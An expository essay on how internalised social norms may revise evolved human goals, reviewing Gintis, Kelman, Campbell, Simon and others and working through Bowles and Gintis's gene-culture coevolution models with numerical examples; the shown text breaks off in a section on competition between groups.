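# Internalised norms as a way of revising evolved human goals, and their limits

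## What is an internalised norm, and what evolved goals could it revise?

People internalise a norm when they come to want to do what those around them say they ought to do. A child who at first tells the truth to avoid a scolding may, as an adult, feel ashamed to lie even to a stranger who could never find out. Sociologists have long used the idea to explain why most people keep most rules when nobody is watching. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2003) applied it to evolution, arguing that inherited drives lag behind a fast-changing environment and that internalised norms can correct them much sooner than genetic change could.

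### Drives that once served reproduction

An individual's fitness is its expected reproductive success. Inclusive fitness also counts its effects on the reproduction of relatives. Natural selection spreads the traits of individuals with high fitness. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2015), two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, write that "organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers," rejecting the inference that animals, including people, try to leave as many descendants as they can.

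They reason that a mutation can alter a neural circuit and so change how an animal responds to information, such as whether it runs when it sees a stalking lion. Circuits whose responses happened to leave more copies of the underlying genes became more common, but the circuits themselves contain no measure of fitness. A circuit that links the sight of a lion to running will keep doing so in surroundings where running no longer helps. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that selection needs hundreds of generations to build a circuit of any complexity, and conclude that even the time since farming began has been too short. That conclusion is less secure than they suggest, because some twelve thousand years of farming come to four or five hundred human generations, but contraceptives and cheap refined sugar are far more recent.

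The appetite for sugar is an everyday example of an evolved goal. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth*, a review from 2006, sweetness attracts people because it signals calories and also safety, since sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. The liking is present at birth, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a twin study from 2025, cites newborns' facial expressions and sucking as evidence. Foragers benefited from eating ripe fruit on sight, before it spoiled or somebody else took it. In a modern food shop, as *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes, the same appetite never switches off, and it contributes to obesity and diabetes. In the UK, only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep to the recommended intake of free sugars. Artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories altogether, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain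 Axis* (2025) discusses, so someone drinking a diet cola satisfies the drive without getting the energy that made it useful.

Sugar illustrates well that a drive can persist when it no longer brings its old benefit, but it does not fully explain unhealthy eating. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, a 2014 paper, warns that a mismatch with ancestral scarcity is not enough to explain it, because food preferences also depend on culture and the present environment.

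People's desires diverge from evolutionary fitness even in matters of reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides observe that many men will pay for sex that they hope will produce no child, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. Across wealthy nations, the people who could afford more children choose to have fewer. Both patterns would be hard to explain if people sought fitness. They make sense if people want sex, comfort, status and the company of children they already have, desires that used to result in large families and now often do not.

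### Objective function, fitness, group success, welfare

An agent's objective function is whatever its choices in effect maximise. In animals this is a bundle of drives and preferences that selection has shaped. A common way to write it is to suppose that the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ p(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, p(o | a) is how likely the agent takes each outcome to be after that action, and U(o) is how strongly the agent's drives favour it. Nobody supposes that a person reaching for cake does this sum. The formula only separates two things that jointly produce a choice, what the person expects and what the person wants.

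Unlike U, fitness depends on the action and the environment, whatever the agent expects or wants. In the environment where a drive evolved, actions that scored high on U also tended to score high on fitness. When the environment changes, the fitness ranking of the actions can change while U stays the same. The evolved goals that a norm could usefully revise are those for which this has happened.

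"Usefully" is ambiguous, however, because a revised goal might serve things other than fitness. Suppose ten households live under threat of night raids. Keeping watch lowers the watcher's expected number of surviving children by 0.1, through danger and lost sleep, and adds 0.3 in total across the other nine households. If all ten keep watch, each gains 0.3 from its neighbours and loses 0.1, so it ends 0.2 ahead. A household that sleeps while the others watch ends 0.3 ahead. A norm of keeping watch therefore makes the group more successful but leaves each person who obeys it with lower fitness than if they shirked. Neither effect determines the watcher's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. One watcher may take pride in the duty and enjoy the company, while another may dread every night of it.

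A couple who stop at one child may live better but have lower fitness. Gintis lists norms that tend to raise the fitness of those who hold them, such as good hygiene, steady work habits and concern for the future. He also lists norms that subordinate the individual to the group, such as bravery and fairness, and allows for norms that harm both, such as those that encourage displays of physical prowess. Calling any of these norms "adaptive" or "good for people" is ambiguous without specifying the measure.

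### Following a rule for its own sake

Gintis defines an internal norm as a pattern of behaviour "enforced in part by internal sanctions", including shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Other people may still praise and punish, but someone who has internalised the norm would feel bad about breaking it even without them. In economic terms, Gintis says that humans have "socially programmable objective functions", meaning that other people can alter a person's objective function, U.

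Most social influence changes people's beliefs, which is a more modest effect than changing their goals. In Gintis's terms, beliefs concern the constraints on action (doing X will lead to Y), while values are the goals of action. Someone who gives up sweets after learning that they rot teeth has changed a belief, but already wanted healthy teeth. Coming to see gluttony as shameful, by contrast, gives a person a new goal.

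A person who has internalised honesty may tell the truth even when lying would be profitable. For example, two people might each be selling a cart with a cracked axle that the buyer cannot see. Hiding the crack would bring in an extra 20 coins, but if the buyer found out, the seller would lose 100 coins' worth of future trade. The first seller complies instrumentally, following a rule only because doing so benefits them, and so lies whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 50 coins and the seller tells the truth. With a 5% chance, it is only 5 coins and the seller lies. The second seller has internalised honesty, and would feel shame equivalent to losing 40 coins if they lied. Even with a 5% chance of discovery, lying would carry an expected loss equivalent to 45 coins, so this seller points out the crack. As Gintis says, a norm will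 therefore be more common where people internalise it than where they follow it only when it suits them.

Nobody could tell the two sellers apart while lies are likely to be discovered. Gintis notes that sociopaths, whose capacity to internalise norms is weak or absent, often imitate people who have it, showing empathy and helpfulness for as long as this serves them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives a counterfactual test, in which instrumental compliance disappears once reward, punishment and social expectation are removed. Real motives are seldom so easy to separate. For example, Gintis points out that people often believe immoral acts cause disease, just as dirt does. A seller who tells the truth only for fear of falling ill has a mistaken belief about lying rather than an internalised norm against it, and would lie if better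 medical knowledge corrected that belief.

An internalised norm can also be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a diner who feels motivated to follow a rule of tipping 20% but keeps the money anyway. The honest seller with the cart would lie for 200 coins. Gintis (2011), in *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, recommends treating honesty as one of the things people value and trade off against each other, rather than as a constraint on the actions open to them.

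He supports this with an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy on 450 undergraduates in pairs. In each pair, an adviser saw two ways of dividing some money and told the partner, who could not see the amounts, which one would pay the partner more. Since 82% of the advisers expected their partners to follow the advice, advisers who cared only about money should have lied every time. When a lie gained the adviser 1 and cost the partner 10, 17% lied. When it gained 1 and cost 1, 36% lied. When it gained 10 and cost 10, 52% lied. Many advisers gave up money to avoid lying to an anonymous partner, though fewer did so when lying paid more. But the rate of lying also doubled between the first two cases, where the adviser's gain was the same and only the partner's loss fell, so concern for the partner must have influenced advisers alongside any attachment to the truth.

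The capacity to internalise norms is distinct from the norms a person internalises. In an influential account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argue that the mental machinery for acquiring norms and acting on them is innate, while the norms themselves come from the society in which a person grows up. This would explain why every known culture has norms and why the norms differ so much. Whether the machinery is innate is still disputed, but the distinction holds either way.

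People acquire the content of their norms in several ways. In vertical transmission, children acquire norms from their parents. In oblique transmission, they acquire them from other adults, such as teachers and elders. In payoff-based copying, people switch to the behaviour of those who seem to be doing better, so an honest seller who sees liars prosper may begin to lie.

### From Durkheim to Kelman

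The idea is much older than its evolutionary version. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, thought education turned a biological creature into a social one. Sigmund Freud placed internalised norms in the superego, the part of the mind that takes over parents' prohibitions and produces guilt when they are broken. He thought this never ended the conflict between human nature and civilised order.

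In the middle of the twentieth century, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons drew on both to explain why a society of people pursuing their own ends does not collapse into a war of all against all, a question he took from Thomas Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), he argued that long contact with parents and other important figures makes shared values part of the personality. People still choose what they prefer, but their preferences already conform to what others expect of them, so outside sanctions are unnecessary where internalisation succeeds. Dennis Wrong's 1961 essay *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* criticised this picture of people as "oversocialized". Gintis's "in part" and his inclusion of payoff-based copying are concessions to that criticism. Parsons also did not explain where the shared values came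 from or how they change, which an evolutionary account tries to do.

Some of Parsons's rivals thought people could follow norms faithfully without internalising them. In social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed from the early 1970s, people follow a group's rules to confirm that they belong to it. In *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023) contrast values absorbed in childhood, which should change slowly, with norms that express membership, which can change as soon as a person joins a different group.

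The social psychologist Herbert Kelman had already allowed for both possibilities in the 1950s, as Kelman (2006) recounts in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. In his doctoral research, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions and then wrote essays on the subject. Strong instructions and an assured reward led more of them to support the message in their essays, but the pupils under less pressure changed their opinions more. Public conformity and private acceptance evidently differed. Kelman then came to think that this division was too coarse, because religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" did change their beliefs, but the new beliefs still depended on outside support. He ended with three processes, which the cart seller can again illustrate.

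| Process | Why the person accepts the influence | When the behaviour appears | The seller's reason for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or avoid a punishment | When the influencer can observe it | The market inspector is nearby |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship that is part of the person's self-image | When that relationship is in mind | "Members of our guild don't cheat" |
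| Internalisation | Because the behaviour fits the person's own values | Whenever those values are relevant | Cheating a buyer is wrong |

Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker was presented as having power over rewards, as attractive, as a credible expert, or as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one without surveillance but with the speaker in mind, and one with neither. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only under surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as the students had the speaker in mind, and the expert's persisted in all three conditions. These results match Kelman's prediction, but they show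 how a single recording affected questionnaire answers, whereas a child acquires a conscience over years.

Kelman's "internalisation" is also narrower than Gintis's. For Kelman, people internalise an idea when it fits values they already hold, typically because a credible source has shown them a better way to serve those values. Suppose a seller who already cares about customers' safety learns from a wheelwright that cracked axles kill, and starts to disclose them. Kelman would call this internalisation, but by Gintis's distinction it is a new belief that serves an old value. Conversely, a girl may take up honesty out of attachment to her father, which Kelman would class as identification, and find thirty years later that she cannot lie comfortably even when she isn't thinking of him. By then she has an internal norm in Gintis's sense, however she acquired it.

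## Why might a species gain from letting culture change its goals?

In 2003 Gintis argued that selection favours people whose goals others can alter, even though such people are easy to exploit. Parents, priests and rulers can teach a child to want what suits them, so selection would seem to favour people who keep their inherited goals and treat everyone else's rules as facts to work around. Gintis's argument has five steps.

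1. Animals, including people, maximise an evolved objective function, not fitness.
2. In a constant environment that function tracks fitness closely, because individuals whose wants lead them astray leave fewer descendants.
3. Cultural change made human societies more complex and altered the human environment quickly, in surroundings that already varied a great deal. Genes could not keep up, so the wants of an unsocialised human drifted away from fitness.
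4. Copying successful people does not close the gap, because people copy those who get what everyone already wants, whether or not they leave many descendants.
5. A non-genetic way of moving goals back towards fitness would therefore have paid well, and so would genes that made people susceptible to it. Gintis takes the internalisation of norms to be that mechanism.

Gintis also built a mathematical model of how genes for internalising could spread, but he admits that it assumes internalising benefits the individual and does not explain why. That explanation has to come from the verbal argument, which also has a large gap, because its five steps do not guarantee that culture will move goals towards fitness rather than away from it.

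### Did human wants fall out of date?

The argument holds only if the environment changes at the right speed. In 2011 Gintis compared three ways of coping with change, using an animal that finds the most food at a certain temperature. If that temperature never changes, genes can carry the information and spare the animal the effort of learning it. If it shifts within a lifetime, the animal has to learn by trial and error. Culture does best in between, when conditions are similar but not identical from one generation to the next. Suppose the best temperature shifts once in ten generations. A youngster who copies well-informed elders will then be right about nine times in ten, whereas genes will need far longer than ten generations to adapt.

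This reasoning shows why it pays to inherit information from one's elders. It does not yet show why anyone should inherit goals from them.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, argues that human wants matched fitness well until quite recently. Among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa, women plan to have well-fed and well-behaved children rather than to maximise their surviving grandchildren, but having such children tends to raise their fitness. He thinks the link between wants and fitness weakened mainly in the last 10,000 years, as societies grew large and stratified and children began to take more of their values from people other than their parents. If he is right, the mismatch that internalisation is supposed to correct arose too late to explain why the capacity to internalise norms evolved.

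The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gintis's claim is about what people would want without socialisation, whereas the foragers Sterelny describes are thoroughly socialised. Sterelny thinks that children in small societies inherit values as well as information from their parents, and that seriously harmful values disappear along with the families and groups that hold them. Internalised norms could therefore partly explain why what foragers want fits so well with what improves their fitness. Nobody has observed a community of unsocialised adults, so we can only guess how large the mismatch would be without socialisation.

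Another version of the argument relies on variation between places, which avoids the question of dates. *Culture‐Gene Coevolution* proposes that people have an evolved "norm psychology", a set of expectations and memory biases that helps them pick up local rules and motivations. A species that lives both in deserts and on arctic coasts would gain from such a psychology even if neither place ever changed, because no single set of inborn tastes would suit both.

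### Obeying only when it pays

One might object that a clever agent doesn't need new goals. It could imitate people who have internalised a useful norm, and break the norm whenever that would be better. It should then do at least as well as they do, because they follow the norm even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Gintis replies that such agents fail to imitate internalisers "not because they cannot, but because they do not want to". An agent who obeys "when it pays" is judging by its own objective function, not counting descendants as the objection assumes. Suppose a herder has enough food to raise a fourth child but prefers to use it for feasts that bring him status. He knows the feasts will leave him with fewer descendants and holds them anyway. A norm of putting one's children first would raise his fitness, but he would never adopt it as a strategy, because he chooses strategies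 to get what he wants, and he wants the feasts.

The reply works for the herder, but many of the norms on Gintis's list are different. People who keep clean fall ill less often, and people who work steadily eat better. Almost everybody already wants health and food, so an opportunist who understood what washing does would wash. People who neglect such things often don't know the benefits, or the benefits come too late to move them. If they just don't know the benefits, they can learn them without changing their goals.

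### Why change goals and not just beliefs?

Economists have asked a similar question about genes. Selection favours those who leave descendants, so why did it not make leaving descendants people's only goal and give them the intelligence to pursue it?

One answer, from the economist Arthur Robson, is that people who cared only about having descendants would learn far too slowly. Robson imagines agents who must find out by experience which foods are most useful where they live. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain in *Information, evolution and utility* that an agent who cared only about descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. Suppose one diet leads to an average of 4.0 surviving children and another to 4.2, each with a standard deviation of 2. By the usual statistical standards, it would take almost 1,600 lifetimes on each diet to tell them apart reliably. An agent who enjoys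 certain nutrients, by contrast, gets feedback from every meal.

Samuelson and Swinkels add that generations of selection have in effect tested which responses work, but individuals cannot inherit the results as well-founded beliefs. They can inherit an attraction to some things and an aversion to others. Individuals also know things that could not have been encoded in their genes, such as which bushes are bare this week. It therefore makes sense for selection to fix some intermediate goals and leave individuals to find the means. A footnote in *Information, evolution and utility* gives the example of moths, which behave as if they valued flying towards light, presumably because they cannot work out the benefits of meeting other moths there.

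This division of labour can produce wants that look perverse. Samuelson and Swinkels's main example is that people's preferences often depend on tempting alternatives they do not choose, as when a diner is content with a salad until a cake arrives at the next table. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, start from psychologists' reports that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose, and argue that this may also be the solution to an evolutionary design problem. If so, giving up an evolved goal may reduce a person's welfare less than the strength of the desire suggests.

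The same reasoning extends to culture. A community can build up practical knowledge over generations that none of its members could reconstruct. Sterelny recalls the Burke and Wills expedition across central Australia. Almost all its members died in country where local people lived untroubled, thanks to knowledge their ancestors had accumulated. Even if elders have forgotten why a practice works, or never knew, they can still teach that decent people do things this way. A child who comes to value the practice will keep it up without an explanation.

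Goals are riskier to inherit than beliefs, however. As Sterelny points out, a false belief tends to make a person's plans fail, which gives them a chance to notice the mistake. A goal that harms fitness gives no such warning, because the person can achieve it and see nothing wrong. The herder's feasts, for example, may be a complete success. Teaching goals therefore gives a community behaviour that doesn't depend on understanding, but ordinary experience doesn't correct harmful goals as it does mistaken beliefs.

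### Children who cannot see the point

In 2011 Gintis gave a more specific account of how the capacity to internalise norms began. Once a culture becomes complex enough, children need their whole childhood to master it, and their elders impose the training on them. Learning to hunt, or to recognise and prepare nutritious food, brings no immediate reward. A seven-year-old who is still bad at cracking nuts would eat more if she begged from her aunt. Gintis supposes that children who responded to their teachers' rewards and punishments grew up more competent and left more descendants than children who didn't. Internalising the norms that went with the skills would then raise fitness directly. Once the necessary brain structures existed, they could also support other things, including moral values and the pleasure of helping others.

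This argument improves on the general one by showing that children would benefit from a new goal even if their adult wants matched fitness perfectly, because a child cannot yet see what the training is for. It also explains why the young should be more open to influence than the old.

But a child who practises for praise and stops when the teacher leaves has not internalised a norm. All social animals respond to rewards from others, as Gintis says. He needs a further benefit to explain why the child would follow the norm for its own sake, such as practice that continues when no adult is watching or teaching that takes less of the adults' time. Both are plausible, though Gintis does not show that either was large enough to matter. A child who simply believed adults when they said the skill would be useful one day might do nearly as well, provided a reward years away could motivate her.

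### Rules that save calculation

Deciding what to do is slow and prone to error, even for someone with the right goals and good information. In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis give this as a further reason for internalising norms, drawing on John Stuart Mill and the economist Ronald Heiner. Mill considered the complaint that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of every act. He replied that sailors go to sea with the nautical almanac already calculated, and people can carry moral rules through life in the same way.

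Heiner's 1983 paper *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* adds that flexibility can do harm even when thinking is free. Suppose that breaking a rule would be a good idea on a fraction π of occasions, bringing a gain g, and a bad idea on the rest, bringing a loss l. Someone who judges each case breaks the rule with probability r when it is right to do so and with probability w when it is wrong. Compared with always keeping the rule, judging each case gains πrg and loses (1 − π)wl on average, so it is worth doing only if

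r / w > (l / g) · (1 − π) / π.

The left side measures how reliably the person can tell good exceptions from bad ones. The right side rises as mistakes do more harm and as good exceptions become rarer.

The seller of the cracked cart shows how demanding this is. Lying gains the seller 20 coins, but being caught loses 100, so a failed lie costs a net 80. Suppose one buyer in ten would never find out, and the seller is good at spotting them, recognising 90% of these safe buyers and mistaking only 10% of the others for safe. Averaged over all sales, lying to the buyers who seem safe gains 1.8 coins and loses 7.2, so the seller would do better never to lie. Judging each case would become worthwhile only if the seller mistook fewer than 2.5% of the dangerous buyers for safe.

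This argument applies even to an agent whose only goal is fitness, provided that the agent sometimes misjudges its situation. It therefore gives a second answer to the objection about clever opportunists, who would outperform people of principle if their judgement were perfect but may not if it is ordinary.

The calculation supports a firm rule, which need not be a moral one. A seller could adopt honesty as a business policy and feel nothing about it. But the seller could then reconsider the policy whenever a buyer looks safe to cheat, and the seller's judgement of who is safe to cheat has proved unreliable. If cheating brought shame equivalent to losing 40 coins, the seller would have no reason to reconsider, because the shame would outweigh a gain of 20 coins however gullible the buyer seemed. This is a sensible reason to back rules with feelings, but only when the rules themselves are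 good.

### Campbell's version

In his 1975 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, the psychologist Donald Campbell described moral tradition as opposing evolved drives. He began by comparing human cities with the colonies of social insects. Worker ants are mostly sterile, so they do not compete to reproduce, and selection can make them thoroughly cooperative. Human cooperators do compete to reproduce, so selection keeps favouring some selfishness in them. Campbell concluded that people owe their large-scale cooperation to social evolution, which produced moral traditions that preach against vices such as greed, cowardice and dishonesty.

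Campbell expected preachers to deliberately ask for more than the group needed. Suppose people's drives led them to share 10% of a catch, but the group did best when they shared 30%. If the moral rule was to share 30%, people would share somewhere between 10% and 30%. A rule of 50% might get them to share the 30% the group needed. Campbell used this reasoning to criticise his fellow psychologists, who he thought were too ready to treat impulses as healthy and inhibitions as harmful. In his view, long survival had tested old traditions in a way that most psychological theories had not been tested.

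Campbell and Gintis both think culture counteracts inherited drives, but they disagree about what is wrong with those drives. Campbell thinks selfishness still serves the individual's fitness, and that tradition restrains it for the sake of the group, as when households keep watch against night raids. This explains why groups would teach restraint, but not why selection would favour teachable individuals when unteachable ones would have more children. Gintis answers that internalising benefits the individual first, through norms such as cleanliness and steady work, and that norms of self-sacrifice spread by hitchhiking on the same capacity.

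### Can an objective function explain anything?

All of this describes people as maximising something, and some economists regard that description as empty. In *Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay on Gintis's work, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues that it fits any behaviour. If somebody takes $4 when $5 is on offer, a defender can say that the person enjoys losing or likes to see others win. If a customer orders steak one day and fish the next, the defender can say circumstances changed. Utility is unobservable, so no evidence could show that a person is not maximising it. Hodgson also objects that the theory assumes fixed preferences, applies as well to bacteria as to people, and reduces moral duty to a matter of taste. Gintis had conceded part of this in 2015, when he and Dirk Helbing wrote that the rational choice model "expresses" preferences but does not explain them.

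The usual defence is that maximisers must at least be consistent, and Gintis cites an experiment that tested whether people are. James Andreoni and John Miller repeatedly asked 176 economics students to divide between 40 and 100 tokens with a stranger. The exchange rate varied, so that giving the stranger one point meant giving up anything from a quarter of a point to four points. The researchers then looked for contradictions, the simplest being when a student chose division A when B was available, and in another round chose B when A would have left tokens to spare. Only 18 of the 176 contradicted themselves, whereas between 78% and 95% would have done so if they had chosen at random. Only four of the violations were at all significant. About 23% of the students were perfectly selfish, while 14% divided the money equally at every exchange rate.

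Hodgson can reply that a sufficiently inventive theorist would have explained away any contradictions. Hodgson's objection is much weaker when the theorist has specified the contents of the objective function beforehand, though it is sound if the function may contain anything. This test allowed only money kept and money given, so the students could have failed it. Even so, consistent choices do not show where a preference came from. A student whose parents taught her to share and one who was born generous could make identical divisions.

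Gintis's claim that socialisation changes people's objective functions can be read in two ways, depending on what "utility" means. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, distinguishes utility as a bare measure of what people choose from utility as a representation of what they value, which may include moral commitments that bring them no pleasure. If utility only measures choices, the claim means only that people brought up differently behave differently, and one could even keep a single fixed function for all humanity by listing upbringing among the circumstances. If utility represents what people value, the claim is about motives and could be false. For example, someone who had merely learnt to avoid punishment would have the same values as before.

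The richer reading also needs evidence besides the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as guilt over an undiscovered offence, and it needs a history of the norm. Sterelny's example is the preference for sons in parts of East Asia, which persists even where women are scarce. A model that simply added a strong preference for boys to the parents' utility functions would predict their choices correctly but would not explain how the norm arose or why it lasts.

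## How could genes for internalising norms spread, and what do the models show?

Gintis took the core of his genetic model from the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted to explain why natural selection hasn't removed people's tendency to help non-relatives, even when those who help have fewer children as a result. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), Simon traced this tendency to two human traits. People are docile, in the old sense of teachable, so they accept much of what others tell them without testing it. Their rationality is also bounded, meaning they lack the time, information and brainpower to test it all.

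Suppose lessons about food, tools and illness raise teachable people's fitness by d, but their teachers also persuade them to make sacrifices for the group that lower it by c. Everyone in the group shares the benefits of those sacrifices, teachable or not, so they don't affect who has more children. Teachable people therefore have more surviving children whenever d exceeds c. If the lessons add 0.3 surviving children and keeping the night watch takes away 0.1, a teachable villager has 0.2 more than one who refuses all instruction. A villager who took the lessons and skipped the watch would have even more, but Simon thought bounded rationality keeps people from reliably telling which lessons benefit them.

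The argument holds only if d is positive. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a later paper on Simon's account, examines his assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. Where what elders teach is mostly wrong, d is negative and selection favours people who resist teaching. Simon's comparison also leaves out how teachable people pass on their teachability and what they have learned. This matters because a trait that benefits its bearer can still die out if the bearer's children don't acquire it.

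### A gene for one useful norm

In *A Cooperative Species*, Bowles and Gintis explicitly modelled the inheritance of a gene with two variants, or alleles, only one of which gives its carriers the capacity to internalise norms. People have two copies of most genes, but the model gives each person one to simplify the algebra. The capacity reduces its carriers' fitness by a fraction u, because it takes up brain tissue and makes behaviour less flexible. But carriers can also acquire a norm such as "be clean", which raises fitness by a fraction f. Bowles and Gintis set u at 0.01 and f at 0.06 in their simulations.

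| Type of person | Fitness | With u = 0.01, f = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-carrier (cannot hold the norm) | 1 | 1 |
| Carrier without the norm | 1 − u | 0.99 |
| Carrier with the norm | (1 − u)(1 + f) | 1.049 |

Couples form at random, and each child is equally likely to inherit either parent's allele. A carrier child always acquires the norm if both parents hold it and never does if neither holds it. If only one parent holds it, the child acquires it with probability b.

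Three uniform populations can reproduce themselves unchanged. If everyone is a carrier with the norm, an occasional non-carrier has a fitness of 1, compared with 1.049 for everyone else, so non-carriers stay rare. If everyone is a carrier but nobody has a norm, the unused capacity lowers everyone's fitness, and non-carriers take over. If nobody is a carrier, the outcome depends on b.

To see why, follow a single norm-holding carrier in a population of non-carriers, whose partner will almost certainly be a non-carrier. Where an ordinary couple has two children, this couple has 2(1 − u)(1 + f). Half of those children inherit the allele, and a fraction b of that half learn the norm. Each norm holder therefore leaves b(1 − u)(1 + f) norm-holding children, and the allele spreads from rarity only if

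b(1 − u)(1 + f) > 1.

With the values in the table, the couple has 2.1 children, of whom 1.05 are carriers, so b has to exceed about 0.95. Teaching the norm to 19 of every 20 carrier children, despite the other parent's example, would not quite be enough.

Keeping a norm is far easier than establishing one. Suppose one person in a population of norm-holding carriers drops the norm and marries someone who has kept it. All their children can learn it. The ratio of lapsed children to the number needed to replace the lapsed parent is 2(1 − b)/(1 + f), which is below 1 when b exceeds about 0.47. For any b between 0.47 and 0.95, the capacity therefore persists where it is already common and dies out where it is rare. SIUE's *Socialization*, a set of course notes on the chapter, puts the threshold for spreading from rarity at one half. With these fitness values, a b slightly above one half would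 preserve an established norm but would not establish a new one.

The same difficulty is greater in the two-copy model that Gintis published in 2003. The model sets b at one half, so for the allele to spread from rarity, the useful norm would have to more than double its holder's fitness, after subtracting the fitness lost to the capacity. Teaching by people other than the parents does not help while the allele is rare, because its strength in the model is proportional to the number of people who already hold the norm.

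Gintis suggests four ways the allele could have passed the threshold. The norm might have been valuable enough on its own. The allele might have had other benefits, so that u was negative. Parents with the norm might have been more successful at passing it on than parents without it were at passing on its absence. Or carriers might have tended to marry one another, so that more of their children could learn the norm. The third condition, parental bias, seems the most natural for a norm such as washing, because parents who don't wash seldom teach their children not to. The model identifies conditions that would have been sufficient, but it provides no evidence that any of them held among early humans.

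Most of the stability results in the 2003 paper come from calculating, as above, the factor by which each kind of rare newcomer multiplies in a generation. For the population in which everyone internalises, one factor is exactly 1, so this method can't show whether the population is stable. Gintis relied on simulations instead. He wrote the program twice, in two very different languages, and checked that the results agreed to six decimal places over thousands of generations. He never found a case in which the internalising population was unstable.

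### Adding a norm that costs its holder

Suppose now that everyone has the allele and the useful norm, and that a second norm appears which costs its holder a fraction s of fitness. Let p be the share of people who hold it. Parents pass it on without bias, and three other processes change p from one generation to the next:

- Holders have fewer children, which lowers p by about s · p(1 − p).
- Through oblique transmission, teachers and elders win over a fraction gp of those who lack the norm, which raises p by g · p(1 − p).
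- Through payoff-based copying, holders who meet someone better off drop the norm with a probability equal to a times the difference in fitness, which lowers p by about a · s · p(1 − p).

Adding these together gives

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) · [g − s(1 + a)].

The part before the bracket is positive whenever some people hold the norm and others don't. The sign of the bracket therefore decides the direction of change at every value of p, and the costly norm takes over from any starting point if

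a < (g − s)/s.

Bowles and Gintis set s at 0.03, and in their simulation g settled at about 0.083 and a at about 0.26. The right-hand side is then 1.77, so copying would have to be almost seven times as strong to stop the norm. The bracket comes to about 0.045. At that rate, a norm that 2% of people hold would reach half the population in about 86 generations, or a little over two thousand years.

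That wide margin depends on how people copy each other. In the 2003 version, someone who meets a better-off person switches with a fixed probability a, however small the gain, and the costly norm is stable only if a is below (g − s)/(1 − g). With the same values of s and g, this limit is 0.058, so the norm would disappear if a were 0.26. A costly norm therefore survives much more easily among people who switch only for large gains than among people who imitate anyone slightly more successful. Neither version of the model is based on measurements of which kind of copying is more common.

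The allele survives because the useful norm's benefit outweighs the costly norm's harm. A carrier with both norms has a fitness of 0.99 × 1.06 × 0.97, or about 1.018, which still beats the non-carrier's 1. The costly norm hitchhikes on the capacity to internalise norms, which the useful norm's benefit keeps in the population. But if s rose above about 0.047, non-carriers would have more children than people with both norms, and selection would begin to remove the capacity. This limit is the genetic version of Simon's requirement that d exceed c.

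Gintis argues that it would be hard for selection to produce people who absorb useful norms and reject those that reduce their fitness, because norms carry no label that genes could respond to. A mutation that made people immune to one harmful norm would eliminate that norm, but others would take its place. He adds that a general ability to tell useful norms from harmful ones would be complex, so mutations would damage it more often than they built it.

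Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, find it implausible that people absorb norms indiscriminately. Many altruistic acts involve an obvious sacrifice, because they take up time, mean passing up something worth stealing, or risk death in war. They think it more likely that people copy others to help choose between options they already know something about. Gintis's reply works against a gene for rejecting a specific norm, but less well against a general caution that makes people harder to persuade the more a norm visibly demands of them. Such caution would lower g for the most demanding norms, but not for modest ones whose demands are hard to see. Hitchhiking is therefore a better explanation of small routine sacrifices than of dying in battle.

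### Competition between groups

The condition a < (g − s)/s has no term for the norm's effect on the group. Any benefit or harm to the group falls on holders and non-holders alike, so it doesn't affect which of them has more children. A custom of ruinous feuding would spread through a village as fast as a custom of keeping watch if s, g and a were the same for both. If internalised norms tend to be helpful, something outside the condition must select for them, and Gintis proposes competition between groups.

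*Two Book Reviews of A Cooperative Species* (2012) describes why many biologists distrust such explanations. The strength of selection at any level depends on how much the units vary and how closely that variation is related to their success. When a trait is genetic, selection among individuals is almost always stronger than selection among groups. Migration is an important reason, because it keeps mixing the groups' genes. Gintis answers that the fitness-reducing norm is cultural. Newcomers can adopt the norms of the group they join, so groups can remain different even when people constantly move between them.

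Gintis tested this in 2003 with a simulation of 256 groups of 100 people on a grid. Each group received its own norm, which lowered the fitness of people who followed it and had an effect on the group that ranged from very harmful to very helpful. The groups also differed at random in s, g, a and the tendency of similar people to marry each other. To make it harder for altruism to spread, he had migrants, typically 5% of a group in each round, abandon the norm when they moved. Copies of other groups replaced any group that shrank below a minimum size.

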